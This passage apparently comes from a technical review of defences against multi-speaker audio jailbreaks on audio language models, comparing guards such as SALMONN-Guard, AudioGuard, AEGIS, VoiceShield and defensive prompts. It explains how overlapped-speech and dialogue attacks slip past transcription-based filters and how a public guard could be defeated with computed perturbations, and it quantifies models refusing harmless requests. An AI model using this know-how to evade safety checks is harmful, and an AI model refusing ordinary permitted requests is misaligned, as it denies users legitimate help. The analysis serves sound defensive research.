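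An input filter can stop a harmful request only if the request survives transcription and the guard then flags it. Ignoring cases in which the guard flags a faulty transcript by luck, the share it blocks is

$$P(\text{blocked}) = P(\text{survives transcription}) \times P(\text{flagged, if it survives})$$

The percentages below are invented. The last two rows compare a system that passes the audio to the model with one that passes the transcript instead.

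| | Overlapped speech | Dialogue attack |
|---|---|---|
| Survives transcription | 40 | 95 |
| Guard flags those that survive | 90 | 60 |
| **Blocked** | **36** | **57** |
| Harmful request reaches the model as audio | 64 | 43 |
| Harmful request reaches the model as a transcript | 4 | 38 |

For overlapped speech, the recogniser is the bottleneck. Even a perfect guard would block only 40% of the requests, whereas speech separation that raised the survival rate to 70% would let the existing guard block 63%. For dialogues, improving the guard makes more sense. If joint judgement raised its detection rate from 60% to 90%, the filter would block 85.5% of the requests.

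Replacing the audio with a transcript helps a lot against overlapped speech, because the 60% of requests that the recogniser loses never reach the model. It hardly helps with dialogues, where nearly all the words are transcribed. Requests that reach the model don't always succeed as attacks, since the model may still refuse them.

The 4% in the table applies only when the attacker wants the model to carry out a hidden request, as in the test by Wang and colleagues. In the yes-or-no test by Yang and colleagues, a transcript without the harmful voice makes the model more likely to approve of the recording, so the replacement design would fail on most of the 60% that the recogniser loses.

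### What sound adds to a transcript

A judge that also hears the audio might catch what transcripts lose. Ivry and Watanabe tested whether adding audio helps and got mixed results. They started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories such as deception and violence and at five levels of severity. A speech synthesiser voiced each new turn in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 dialogues, each with one unsafe turn. On a sample, human raters who had both the audio and the text recognised 97.2% of the unsafe dialogues but also flagged 15.3% of the harmless ones.

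The researchers then asked models to rate the safety of each dialogue from 0 to 1. They measured sensitivity as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \min_{i=1,\dots,5}(s_0-s_i)$$

where $s_0$ is the average score of the harmless dialogues and $s_i$ the average at severity level *i*. Sensitivity is the drop in the score at whichever level the judge separates least well from harmless speech. It isn't a detection rate, so 0.457 doesn't mean that the judge caught 45.7% of the unsafe dialogues.

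| Judge | Input | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exact transcript | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transcript by Whisper, large version | 0.282 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transcript by Whisper, small version | 0.288 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Audio and exact transcript | 0.280 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Audio only | 0.154 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Audio and exact transcript | 0.231 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Exact transcript | 0.229 |
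| MERaLiON | Audio only | 0.229 |

Llama 3.1 is an ordinary text model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge, not a version of Llama Guard. It easily beat the audio language models when given a perfect transcript, but did only about as well as the best of them when the transcript came from Whisper.

Ivry and Watanabe think that small recognition errors can remove the few words that reveal the harm, which seems plausible but can't be the whole explanation. The small version of Whisper made more than twice as many errors on unsafe turns as the large one, yet the judge did slightly better with the small version's transcripts. Both versions may have changed something else that matters, such as how the transcript divides the conversation into turns, which Ivry and Watanabe also mention. Sensitivity would also fall if the judge gave harmless dialogues lower scores when the transcript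 was imperfect.

Audio was more useful for ranking dialogues by severity. Qwen2-Audio correctly ordered 66.7% of the pairs of severity levels from the transcript alone and 80.0% with the audio added. Across models, the results improved from about 54% to 71% for hate speech and from about 61% to 76% for deception. Audio can also partly make up for a poor transcript. In a second comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked every pair correctly from exact transcripts, but only 40% from transcripts by the large version of Whisper, and 80% when it had both Whisper's transcripts and the audio. However, its sensitivity fell almost to zero with Whisper's transcripts, with or without the audio.

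Audio sometimes interfered with the judgement. When Qwen2-Audio had both the audio and the transcript, its sensitivity differed by an average of 0.294 depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last, compared with 0.029 for the transcript alone. In the second comparison, adding audio lowered its sensitivity from −0.015 to −0.114, which means it rated some unsafe dialogues as safer than the harmless ones on average. The −0.015 is also far below the 0.229 in the table for the same model with exact transcripts, so the precise values deserve little weight.

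To check whether tone affected the judges, Ivry and Watanabe reversed short stretches of the audio, which made the words unintelligible but preserved the rhythm and loudness. Some judges were still affected, but the effects were small, and every effect clearly different from zero made the judges less sensitive or worse at ranking severity. The judges seem to pick up information about tone without using it well.

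Position also affected the text judge. With exact transcripts, its sensitivity differed by 0.310 on average between an unsafe first turn and an unsafe last turn. Ivry and Watanabe suggest scoring turns individually when consistency matters. This has a serious drawback for dialogue attacks, because the plan may emerge only when the guard reads several turns together. A filter could score turns both individually and together, but this would produce more false alarms.

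These experiments used English synthetic speech without overlap. They tested how well models judge a dialogue, not how many jailbreaks a filter would stop.

### Filtering a live conversation

An input filter that has to finish before the model starts answering adds its whole running time to the delay, which matters in spoken conversation. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could respond to speech in 232 milliseconds at best and 320 on average. In a hypothetical case where transcription took 300 milliseconds and the guard another 200, the average would rise to 820 milliseconds, which the user would probably notice.

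By default, the model in OpenAI's programming interface responds when the user stops speaking, and the transcript can arrive after the response has begun. *Realtime conversations*, OpenAI's guide to the interface, explains how to switch off automatic responses so that a developer can check each turn first. It recommends this for moderation if the developer can accept some extra delay.

Answer filters can run while the model is speaking. OpenAI's software kit for voice apps, described in *Building Voice Agents*, by default checks the transcript of the answer every 100 characters, or around seven seconds of speech at a normal rate, and again at the end. The model usually produces text faster than the app plays the speech, so the filter can often cut off an unsafe answer before the user hears it. A developer can instead have the filter wait for the complete transcript, which gives it more context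 but may let the app play part of the answer first.

Such a filter assumes that the transcript matches the spoken answer. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the voice model gpt-realtime-2 reports that two or three times in about two weeks, the model spoke nonsense that did not appear in the transcript. This is only one user's experience, but a text filter would have missed anything harmful in those passages.

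Filtering is even harder with models that listen and speak at the same time, because a turn may have no clear end. A guard might have to judge "You could report it stolen" before the speaker adds "but that would be fraud". Blocking early increases over-refusal, while waiting gives the model time to respond. OpenAI's option of steering or interrupting GPT-Live's answers helps by letting the system intervene later, so it doesn't have to end the conversation at the first suspicious phrase.

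SACRED-Bench's dialogue attacks use finished recordings, so the system can transcribe the whole conversation, separate or label the speakers and judge everything together before it answers. A delay of a few seconds matters much less for an uploaded file than for a spoken exchange.

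## Guard models that listen to the audio itself

A guard model can take the recording itself as input, so it doesn't depend on a speech recogniser to transcribe both voices. SALMONN-Guard works this way, and its developers report large improvements on multi-speaker attacks. AudioGuard, also recent, analyses the sound directly but still uses a transcript for the words. Only their developers seem to have tested either guard so far.

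### Training SALMONN-Guard

In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard*, the preprint of the paper that introduced SACRED-Bench, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni 7B into a guard that filters inputs. It takes the recording and the typed question together, so in principle it could treat the fraudster and the insurance investigator differently.

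The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights of a network unchanged and trains a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, it holds 16 million numbers. At the rank of 32 that Yang and colleagues chose, *B* is 4,000 by 32 and *A* is 32 by 4,000, so training adjusts only 256,000 numbers. They applied these corrections to the language model, the audio encoder and the part that connects the two. Including the encoder could help with overlapped speech, because the language model can't recover a quiet voice that the encoder has discarded.

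GPT-4o wrote new harmful instructions for the training set, modelled on the same three text collections that SACRED-Bench draws on. The set contains 8,545 harmful samples, of which 6,640 are overlapped speech, 919 are dialogues and 986 mix speech with harmful sounds. It also includes 1,828 harmless samples to stop the guard from labelling everything unsafe. Training began with three passes through all the data, followed by five passes through the dialogues only. The second stage makes sense because dialogues are only 9% of the training samples but 55% of the attacks in the test.

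### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The table compares SALMONN-Guard with the model it was built from. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Test | Speakers | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapped speech | Two at once | 99.78 | 12.93 |
| Dialogue attack | Two in turn | 87.02 | 14.08 |
| Speech with harmful sounds | Not a multi-speaker attack | 100.00 | 5.16 |
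| All of SACRED-Bench | Mixed | 92.83 | 11.32 |
| Speech Insertion | One | 23.17 | 0.00 |
| Speech Editing | One | 33.00 | 3.00 |

The paper's abstract gives an overall rate of 20%, but the correct average of the three parts is 11.32%. Without the harmful sounds, the average for the two multi-speaker attacks is 13.8%.

These rates are far below those of any undefended model in the same test, but most of the 14.08% dialogue figure came from misunderstandings (11.93 percentage points) rather than harmful answers (2.15). Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guard keeps harmful output very low. However, they appear to have scored SALMONN-Guard's own responses, as if it were the model answering the user. A confused answer from a chatbot does little damage, but a guard that misunderstands a dialogue may let it through to a model that understands it.

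None of the result tables tests SALMONN-Guard in front of another model, but its effect can be roughly estimated for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a guard, Gemini gave harmful answers to 55.12% of the dialogues. If it did so at the same rate for the 14.08% that SALMONN-Guard fails to refuse, about 7.8% of all dialogue attacks would still produce a harmful answer. The true figure could be higher if the dialogues that SALMONN-Guard misses are also more likely to get harmful answers from Gemini.

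The last two rows test attacks that were not in the training data. Speech Insertion interleaves speech and text, and Speech Editing changes properties of a recording, such as its speed. None of the 246 Speech Insertion attempts succeeded, so the true success rate is probably below 1.2%. The Speech Editing test used 100 recordings with 18 edits each, and the rates are all whole percentages, which suggests one result per original recording. If so, three successes in 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 9%.

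Yang and colleagues conclude that the guard has learned the underlying principles of malicious audio manipulation, but a simpler explanation is that it has learned to recognise harmful subjects. Both tests come from JALMBench, which Feng and colleagues say builds on text benchmarks such as AdvBench. SALMONN-Guard's training instructions were also partly modelled on AdvBench. The result is still useful, but it gives little evidence about how the guard would handle new kinds of multi-speaker attack. There is also no matching test with harmless requests edited in the same ways.

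### How much the benchmark can prove

SALMONN-Guard has an advantage over every other model in the SACRED-Bench comparison because its training data came from the same production process as the test. For each type of attack, the researchers kept the collection that inspired the training prompts out of the test. But both sets were made with GPT-4o, the same speech synthesiser and the same ways of combining voices, which could leave common traces in them.

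A guard could learn, for example, that a quieter synthetic voice under a louder one is usually harmful. Testing it on harmless recordings mixed in the same way would reveal this, but Yang and colleagues say only that their control set contains no harmful content. Judges can also react to the synthesis itself. When Ivry and Watanabe resynthesised harmless turns with the same words, the average safety scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. That effect is small, but their judges had no special training on synthetic attacks, which could have strengthened it.

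Attack success also depends on how the voices are mixed. When Yang and colleagues varied the mixture in a test with 100 recordings, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 41% to 61%. They report no such test for SALMONN-Guard, so its 12.93% applies to one way of making these recordings.

SALMONN-Guard raised no false alarms on the 400 harmless control recordings. The highest false-alarm rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence follows from

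$$(1-p)^{400} = 0.05$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.75%. That would be an excellent rate, but it doesn't cover harmless conversations, which the control set lacks. The gap matters here because the guard's final training stage used only dialogues, and if few of these were harmless, it may have become too suspicious of conversations in general. A fair test would need ordinary meetings and interviews, along with legitimate requests about harmful conversations, like the investigator's.

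### What happened to similar guards

Outside tests of related models suggest this concern is realistic. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models as safety judges for text, images, sound and video. It did not test SALMONN-Guard or AudioGuard, but it did test OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, whose 7B versions also started from Qwen2.5-Omni 7B.

The table shows the audio results, in per cent. The jailbreaks are text attacks read out by a synthesiser and then distorted by the benchmark's makers, so they are spoken prompts, not conversations. For the third column, Wang, Chen and colleagues paired harmless recordings with typed instructions that are common in audio jailbreaks but harmless on their own, such as "Answer the question in the audio." For the last column, they replaced the sound in unsafe requests with silence.

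| Guard | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary spoken requests flagged | Harmless recordings with jailbreak-like text flagged | Silent recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, no guard training | 55 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| OmniGuard 7B | 60 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 81 | 37 | 47 | 2 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, no guard training | 26 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, trained as a guard | 73 | 1 | 14 | 96 |
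| MultiGuard | 100 | 2 | 59 | 84 |

GuardReasoner-Omni and OmniGuard were trained from the same base model. GuardReasoner-Omni caught many more jailbreaks than that model, but it also flagged nearly half of the harmless recordings when the typed text looked suspicious. OmniGuard raised very few false alarms but caught only slightly more jailbreaks than the base model.

Training MiniCPM-o nearly tripled the share of jailbreaks it caught and left false alarms on ordinary requests at 1%, but it also made the model flag 96% of silent recordings, up from none. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on a simple control set. MultiGuard has the same problem, so its perfect score on jailbreaks is not good evidence that it recognises them. SALMONN-Guard raised no false alarms on 400 recordings, but that doesn't rule out a similar fault.

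The third column is also relevant to dialogue attacks, whose typed questions refer to the recording in much the same way as these harmless instructions do. *Omni-UBench* has no dialogue attacks, but it has a similar test that pairs an unsafe image with harmless text. On average, the 15 models caught 63% of these pairs, with results from 21% to 100%.

### AudioGuard's two channels

In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) argue against using one large model for everything, because training it would require many recordings labelled for both sound and meaning, and because different services need different rules. A voice-cloning service, for instance, may mainly need to detect whether a recording imitates a celebrity.

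Their system, published in April 2026, has two channels that can run in parallel. In one, a small classifier called SoundGuard checks the waveform for a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures and harmful sounds such as gunfire. The other transcribes the speech with Whisper and passes the transcript to TextGuard, a version of Google's small Gemma 3 model trained to recognise 15 kinds of harmful content.

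A rule then combines the scores. If $s_k$ is the score for a sound and $c_\ell$ the score for a type of content, a rule applies when

$$s_k \ge \tau_k \quad \text{and} \quad c_\ell \ge \tau_\ell$$

for every sound and type of content it mentions, where each τ is a threshold. One rule could block sexual content in a child's voice, even though neither score alone would trigger it. A developer can change the rules without retraining either model.

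This design only partly addresses multi-speaker jailbreaks. SoundGuard can detect a scream that a transcript omits, but it doesn't recover words that Whisper misses when two people talk at once. The system as described also takes no typed question, so it would have to treat a recording the same way whether the fraudster or the investigator uploaded it.

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on three parts of their own benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, and on four outside benchmarks, but not on SACRED-Bench. They report accuracy, not attack success rates. The speech recordings appear to have one speaker each.

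| Guard | Own benchmark, speech (%) | Average of the four outside tests (%) | Average of all seven tests (%) | Seconds per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7 | 83.6 | 74.0 | 3.25 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9 | 82.3 | 67.2 | 2.54 |

AudioGuard's large lead on the speech recordings comes almost entirely from identifying voices. To be correct, a model had to classify the content and say whether the speaker was a child, a particular celebrity or someone unknown. Developers may train general models not to name people from their voices. On content alone, Gemini 3 scored 93.4% and TextGuard 93.6%. On the four outside tests, AudioGuard's average lead over Gemini 3 is only four points.

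On a set of difficult cloned voices, AudioGuard's accuracy is 89.0% for sound and content together but 79.0% for sound alone. If both judgements have to be correct, the combined figure can't be higher, so at least one of these figures needs correction. The speed comparison is also uneven, since AudioGuard ran on a local graphics processor while the commercial models' times include sending data over the internet.

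The most useful result for transcribe-then-filter systems is that adding transcripts with typical recognition errors to TextGuard's training raised its average accuracy on content from 91.7% to 94.8%, which means over a third fewer mistakes. Kang and colleagues made these transcripts by having a synthesiser read out training texts and a recogniser transcribe them. A developer could try the same method with two voices at once, to train the guard on the broken transcripts that overlapped speech produces.

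The AudioGuard paper tests "noisy-overlap" robustness using background noise rather than a second speaker. The researchers mixed one of ten noise files into each speech recording at a random point. AudioGuard's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%, while Gemini 3's barely changed, from 35.7% to 35.5%.

### The cost of a second model

Training a guard like SALMONN-Guard requires thousands of harmful recordings, and using it means running a second audio model. Its seven billion weights take up at least 14 gigabytes of memory at the precision used in training, about as much as the smaller open models it might protect. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in audio agents, notes that such guards add latency. Yang and colleagues don't report a running time for their guard. AudioGuard takes 1.42 seconds, which would more than quintuple GPT-4o's average response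 time in a live conversation if the system waited for the verdict before answering.

Neither team reports an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat its own guard. AudioGuard classified 95.3% of an existing benchmark correctly, and that benchmark includes optimised perturbations, but they were not designed to defeat AudioGuard. SALMONN-Guard may be particularly exposed because its weights are public. An attacker can download the guard, compute a perturbation that makes it accept a harmful recording, and try the altered recording on a service that uses the guard.

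Feng and colleagues warn that audio guards remain vulnerable to sophisticated perturbations and call for tests with attacks that adapt to the defence. Their survey describes SALMONN-Guard but does not test it. It is unknown how well an adaptive attack would work against SALMONN-Guard, but the Amazon researchers found that an adaptive attack removed most of the protection provided by another defence, noise flooding.

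## The defences measured on the same tests: attack success against refused harmless requests

No published study appears to have compared random smoothing, a self-reminder and transcribe-then-filter on multi-speaker audio, so this comparison draws on separate studies. Liao and colleagues' paper on AEGIS (September 2026) comes closest, testing a defensive system prompt and a speech-recognition step on SACRED-Bench's dialogues. Feng and colleagues compared a prompt with a guard on ten models, and Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, compared three prompts with two answer filters on twelve. In both, a single speaker makes each harmful request. None of the three studies includes random smoothing or gives separate results for overlapped speech.

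### Seven defences on one model

Liao and colleagues compared the defences on Qwen2-Audio. Their tests used the 1,364 dialogues, 946 single-speaker attack recordings from JALMBench and 1,490 more from AJailBench, a similar collection. They used Llama Guard 3 to classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

Over-refusal here is the share of XSTest's harmless but alarming spoken questions whose answers contained typical refusal phrases. The undefended model refused 36.8% of these questions, and the last column shows how many percentage points each defence added to that rate. The other columns give attack success rates in per cent.

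| Defence | Dialogues (two speakers) | JALMBench (one speaker) | AJailBench (one speaker) | Added over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.45 | 16.70 | 12.55 | – |
| JailbreakBench's defensive prompt | 33.94 | 26.96 | 9.73 | 12.0 |
| Whisper preprocessing | 3.17 | 31.09 | 12.15 | 1.4 |
| *ALMGuard* | 43.55 | 22.73 | 13.09 | 12.0 |
| RRS (retraining) | 38.71 | 26.32 | 11.61 | 11.3 |
| OmniSteer (retraining) | 42.96 | 17.02 | 12.21 | 0.8 |
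| SARSteer (steering towards refusal) | 26.91 | 6.13 | 4.43 | 41.6 |
| AEGIS | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5.3 |

The defensive prompt stopped only a fifth of the dialogue attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it made the model refuse nearly half of the harmless questions. Its wording may explain the weak result. The version Peng and colleagues print calls for helpful, honest answers free of harmful or illegal content but never mentions audio, so a model may apply it only to the typed question.

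SARSteer shifts the model's internal activations towards refusal. It did better than the prompt on all three sets of attacks, but Qwen2-Audio with SARSteer refused 78.4% of the harmless questions. *ALMGuard*'s perturbation, which worked well in its developers' single-speaker tests, had no useful effect on any of the three sets.

### What the Whisper step probably did

Whisper preprocessing cut successful dialogue attacks by more than 90% and added only 1.4 points of over-refusal, which appears to be the best trade-off in the table for these attacks. But Liao and colleagues don't say whether the system filtered the transcript or gave it to the model in place of the audio.

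In Liao and colleagues' JALMBench test, the defence nearly doubled the attack success rate. A filter can't do that, because it can only block a request or let it through. The transcript must therefore have replaced the recording or been given to Qwen2-Audio alongside it. Liao and colleagues also name no guard model for this defence, so the 3.17% probably comes from the replacement design without a text guard, with the refusals resulting from Qwen2-Audio's own safety training.

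This would fit Wang and colleagues' evidence that models react better to a fact in text than to the same fact in sound. A less favourable possible explanation is that the system lost the typed question or separated it from the transcript, so the model only commented on the conversation and Llama Guard labelled the comment safe.

The rise on JALMBench's recordings, from 16.70% to 31.09%, has no confirmed explanation. Most of these recordings are plain harmful requests in various languages, accents and voices, and the rest are requests split between speech and typed text. Qwen2-Audio may sometimes fail to recognise the speech and give a harmless answer by accident, which a good transcript would prevent. A transcript may also make the two parts of a split request easier to join. Neither idea explains why the defensive prompt, which does not change the audio, raised the rate to 26.96%. Qwen2-Audio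 may be sensitive to almost any change in how its input is arranged.

The overall effect of the Whisper step depends on the mix of attacks. If attackers used only dialogues and JALMBench's recordings, the step would reduce the total number of harmful answers when dialogues made up more than about 27% of the attacks.

The 3.17% does not correspond to a whole number of dialogues out of 1,364 (43 would be 3.15% and 44 would be 3.23%), although the rates for the other existing defences all do. The 31.09% has the same problem. Liao and colleagues may have used a different number of recordings for these two results.

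### How AEGIS works

Liao and colleagues designed AEGIS to close what they call the risk-to-refusal gap, in which a model's activations reveal a risk but the model still answers. AEGIS adds two small components and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The first component is a gate, a small network attached to one middle layer. It takes the internal state $h$ at the last token of the input and calculates a risk score between 0 and 1:

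$$g = \mathrm{sigmoid}(f(h))$$

If the score is below a threshold, the model answers as usual. Above it, low-rank corrections of the kind used in SALMONN-Guard change the state of each later layer $\ell$:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, g\, B_\ell A_\ell h_\ell$$

The system raises the strength α until the output meets a preset criterion for refusal. If the gate wrongly flags a harmless request, the system will therefore probably refuse it.

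The gate is trained on inputs labelled harmful or harmless, and the corrections are trained to produce the desired answers. Liao and colleagues also tested a version without the gate, which applies the corrections to every input. It was about as safe, but it added 21.9 points of over-refusal, compared with 5.3 with the gate.

The AEGIS row in the table comes from a strict test. For each set of attacks, Liao and colleagues trained AEGIS on the other two sets only. The version that stopped every dialogue attack had thus never trained on SACRED-Bench's dialogues, which makes the 0.00% more impressive than SALMONN-Guard's results on attacks from its own production process. (This procedure produces three versions of AEGIS, but the paper gives a single over-refusal figure, presumably an average.)

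However, the harmless training examples included no conversations. A gate that treats any unfamiliar recording as risky would also score 0.00%, but would refuse to summarise an ordinary meeting. Liao and colleagues did not test harmless dialogues, and XSTest can't reveal this fault because its questions resemble the harmless training examples.

Qwen2-Audio was also a favourable choice of model. On Voxtral Small, 13.2% of JALMBench's attacks and 10.3% of AJailBench's still succeeded under the same strict test, although only 0.4% of the dialogue attacks did. Over-refusal rose from 3.2% to 12.8% on Voxtral Small and from 10.8% to 20.9% on Gemma 4 E4B. Liao and colleagues describe the increase as marginal, but users would probably complain if a service refused two to four times as many harmless requests.

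AEGIS needs access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a closed model can't add it. Liao and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack.

### Why one model scores 42% and 96%

Without a defence, attacks on Qwen2-Audio succeeded in 42.45% of the dialogues according to Liao and colleagues and in 96.48% according to Yang and colleagues. Both used the same 1,364 dialogues, so the rates correspond to 579 and 1,316 successful attacks. The difference between the two results is larger than the effect of most defences.

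Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, because Yang and colleagues also counted misunderstandings as successes. For the two models with a breakdown, misunderstandings added about 9 and 12 percentage points to the success rate. If Qwen2-Audio misunderstood about as many dialogues, removing them would lower its rate to roughly 85%, still twice the figure from Liao and colleagues. A weaker model may well misunderstand more often, but it would have to misunderstand over half of the dialogues to close the gap.

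The judges may also have had different information. Yang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the original harmful request and the behaviour the attacker wanted, then asked whether the answer was useful for that behaviour. Liao and colleagues say only that Llama Guard 3 classified the model's outputs. If it was given the answer alone, or with only the harmless typed question, it could have misclassified advice on faking reviews as ordinary marketing.

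If the second explanation is right and Llama Guard missed harmful answers that looked ordinary, the true attack success rates for the undefended model, the prompt and Whisper preprocessing are all higher than the table shows. AEGIS's rate would be less affected if it stops attacks through plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

Llama Guard recognises openly harmful answers. Peng and colleagues used it as a filter, with GPT-4o as the judge. On plain harmful requests, it caught nearly every answer that GPT-4o considered a successful attack, reducing the attack success rate from 21.5% to 0.4%. Dialogue attacks are a harder test because much of the harm is outside the answer.

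The four studies define success in different ways:

| Study | Judge | What counts as a successful attack | Agreement with humans (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, dialogues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anything except a direct refusal | 0.82 |
| Liao and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | An answer classified as unsafe | Not reported |
| Feng and colleagues | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Specific or directly useful harmful content | 0.86 |
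| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4o | A score of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of harm | 0.97 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. These values show that each judge applies its own study's rule much as people do, but the rules still aren't comparable. Yang and colleagues count a confused answer as a successful attack, while Feng and colleagues count it as a failed one.

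### A guard and a prompt on ten models

Feng and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench and had a synthesiser read them out. They tested ten open models without a defence, with a defensive prompt, and with VoiceShield, a small classifier built on Whisper that blocks suspicious recordings before they reach the model. VoiceShield is a rough stand-in for transcribe-then-filter, since they describe no separate text guard.

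All figures are percentages, averaged over the ten models. In the two attacks with 20 versions, one success among the 20 is enough.

| Input (one speaker) | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Open jailbreak instructions | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Role play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Harmful request among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
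| 20 versions in different voices, styles and languages | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 versions with edited sound | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| **Average attack success** | **24.5** | **16.5** | **6.4** |
| **Harmless requests refused** | **17.1** | **30.7** | **46.1** |

VoiceShield recognises open jailbreak instructions very well but barely helps when the attacker hides the request or varies the voice. Hiding the request is probably the closest of these attacks to a dialogue attack, because harmless material surrounds the harmful part. VoiceShield lowered the success rate of that attack from 16.5% to 15.2%, a difference small enough to be chance.

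The prompt worked against all six kinds of input, but it made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests, even though the prompt tells them to answer such requests normally, including educational and fictional ones about sensitive topics.

The prompt is unlikely to give the same protection against dialogue attacks, because it tells the model to refuse only if "the spoken request" asks for harmful guidance, and the request for the flatmates' letter is typed.

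The prompt's effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. MiDashengLM's average attack success fell from 32.0% to 10.7%, while its over-refusal rose only from 5% to 14%. Audio Flamingo 3's attack success fell from 26.0% to 1.0%, but its over-refusal rose from 6% to 53%. MOSS-Audio 4B already refused 56% of harmless requests without a defence. The prompt raised this to 75% and lowered attack success by only one percentage point.

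On Voxtral Small, the self-reminder prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests hidden among harmless tasks from 39% to 50%. Feng and colleagues tested each model on only 100 requests per attack, so this increase could be due to chance. Voxtral also does not accept a separate system prompt, so they put the instruction in the user's turn, where it may have less effect.

### The price of one prevented answer

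These rates don't show directly how many harmless users a service turns away for each harmful answer it prevents. That number depends on how common attacks are. If a share π of all requests are attacks, it is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)(r_1-r_0)}{\pi(a_0-a_1)}$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the over-refusal rates without and with the defence, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the corresponding attack success rates.

If 1% of a service's 10,000 requests are attacks, VoiceShield refuses 1,346 more of the 9,900 harmless requests, because it raises over-refusal by 13.6 percentage points. It also lowers attack success by 8.0 points, which prevents eight harmful answers from the 100 attacks, or one for about every 168 extra refusals.

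The table repeats the calculation for the other defences. The last three rows use Liao and colleagues' results for Qwen2-Audio, on the assumption that all attacks are SACRED-Bench dialogues.

| Defence | Extra refusals | Harmful answers prevented | Extra refusals per answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceShield, ten models | 1,346 | 8.0 | 168 |
| Defensive prompt, ten models | 2,871 | 18.1 | 159 |
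| JailbreakBench's prompt, dialogues | 1,188 | 8.5 | 140 |
| AEGIS, dialogues | 525 | 42.5 | 12 |
| Whisper preprocessing, dialogues | 139 | 39.3 | 3.5 |

The prompt from Feng and colleagues prevents more than twice as many harmful answers as VoiceShield, but it also refuses more than twice as many harmless requests. The two defences refuse nearly the same number of harmless requests per harmful answer prevented, so by this measure VoiceShield is not the more precise of the two, although Feng and colleagues say it is.

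The results depend heavily on the share of requests that are attacks. If 10% were attacks, the first two ratios of harmless requests refused to attacks stopped would fall to about 15 and 14. If only one in a thousand were, they would rise to roughly 1,700 and 1,600. The choice of average matters much less. Feng and colleagues include plain harmful requests in their average, and leaving these out would give ratios of 150 and 141.

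The harmless requests in the tests may also differ greatly from ordinary traffic. JailbreakBench's harmless set includes requests on sensitive subjects, such as a story whose main character uses heroin, and XSTest consists of questions chosen because they sound alarming. Most requests to a voice assistant are much more mundane. If only one harmless request in 20 resembled the test questions and the defence never refused the others, VoiceShield and the prompt would each add about 8 refusals.

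The error could go the other way for the dialogue rows, because Liao and colleagues measured over-refusal only on single spoken questions. A service that handles recorded conversations needs to know how often a defence refuses harmless conversations. If AEGIS refused half of them, its figure for such a service would be above 100 instead of 12.

### What the defences cost in time

VoiceShield takes 0.136 seconds per request on a fast graphics card. That is short compared with the time the tested models took to answer, but it would add over 40% to GPT-4o's average response time in live speech.

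Feng and colleagues report that both defences speed up refusals. Their totals include the time the automatic judge needed, which a real service wouldn't spend. Without it, the average times in seconds are:

| Requests | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused for all ten models | 2.15 | 1.30 | 1.82 |
| Answered by all ten models | 5.35 | 5.90 | 4.05 |

VoiceShield saves time on refusals because a blocked recording never reaches the model, while the prompt saves time by making refusals shorter. The second row is weak evidence of the prompt's effect, because only two of the 200 requests got an answer from every model with the prompt in place, compared with 23 without a defence. Those two may have needed shorter answers.

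Liao and colleagues give no running times. Whisper preprocessing adds a full transcription before the model can start. AEGIS adds little computation to requests below its threshold, but may need several attempts, each stronger than the last, for other requests.

### Filtering the answer instead

Peng and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the 2026 version of *JALMBench*. They used 246 plain harmful requests and eight attacks based on them. One attack can add background speech along with other edits, but the paper gives no separate results for recordings with a second voice.

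The study compared three defensive prompts with two filters that check the models' written answers, Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. It measured the effect on ordinary use with 455 spoken multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. The figures are averages over all twelve models.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Correct answers to harmless questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
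| None | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| Prompt from JailbreakBench | 43.7 | 38.1 |
| Prompt from FigStep | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| Prompt from AdaShield | 34.1 | 34.0 |
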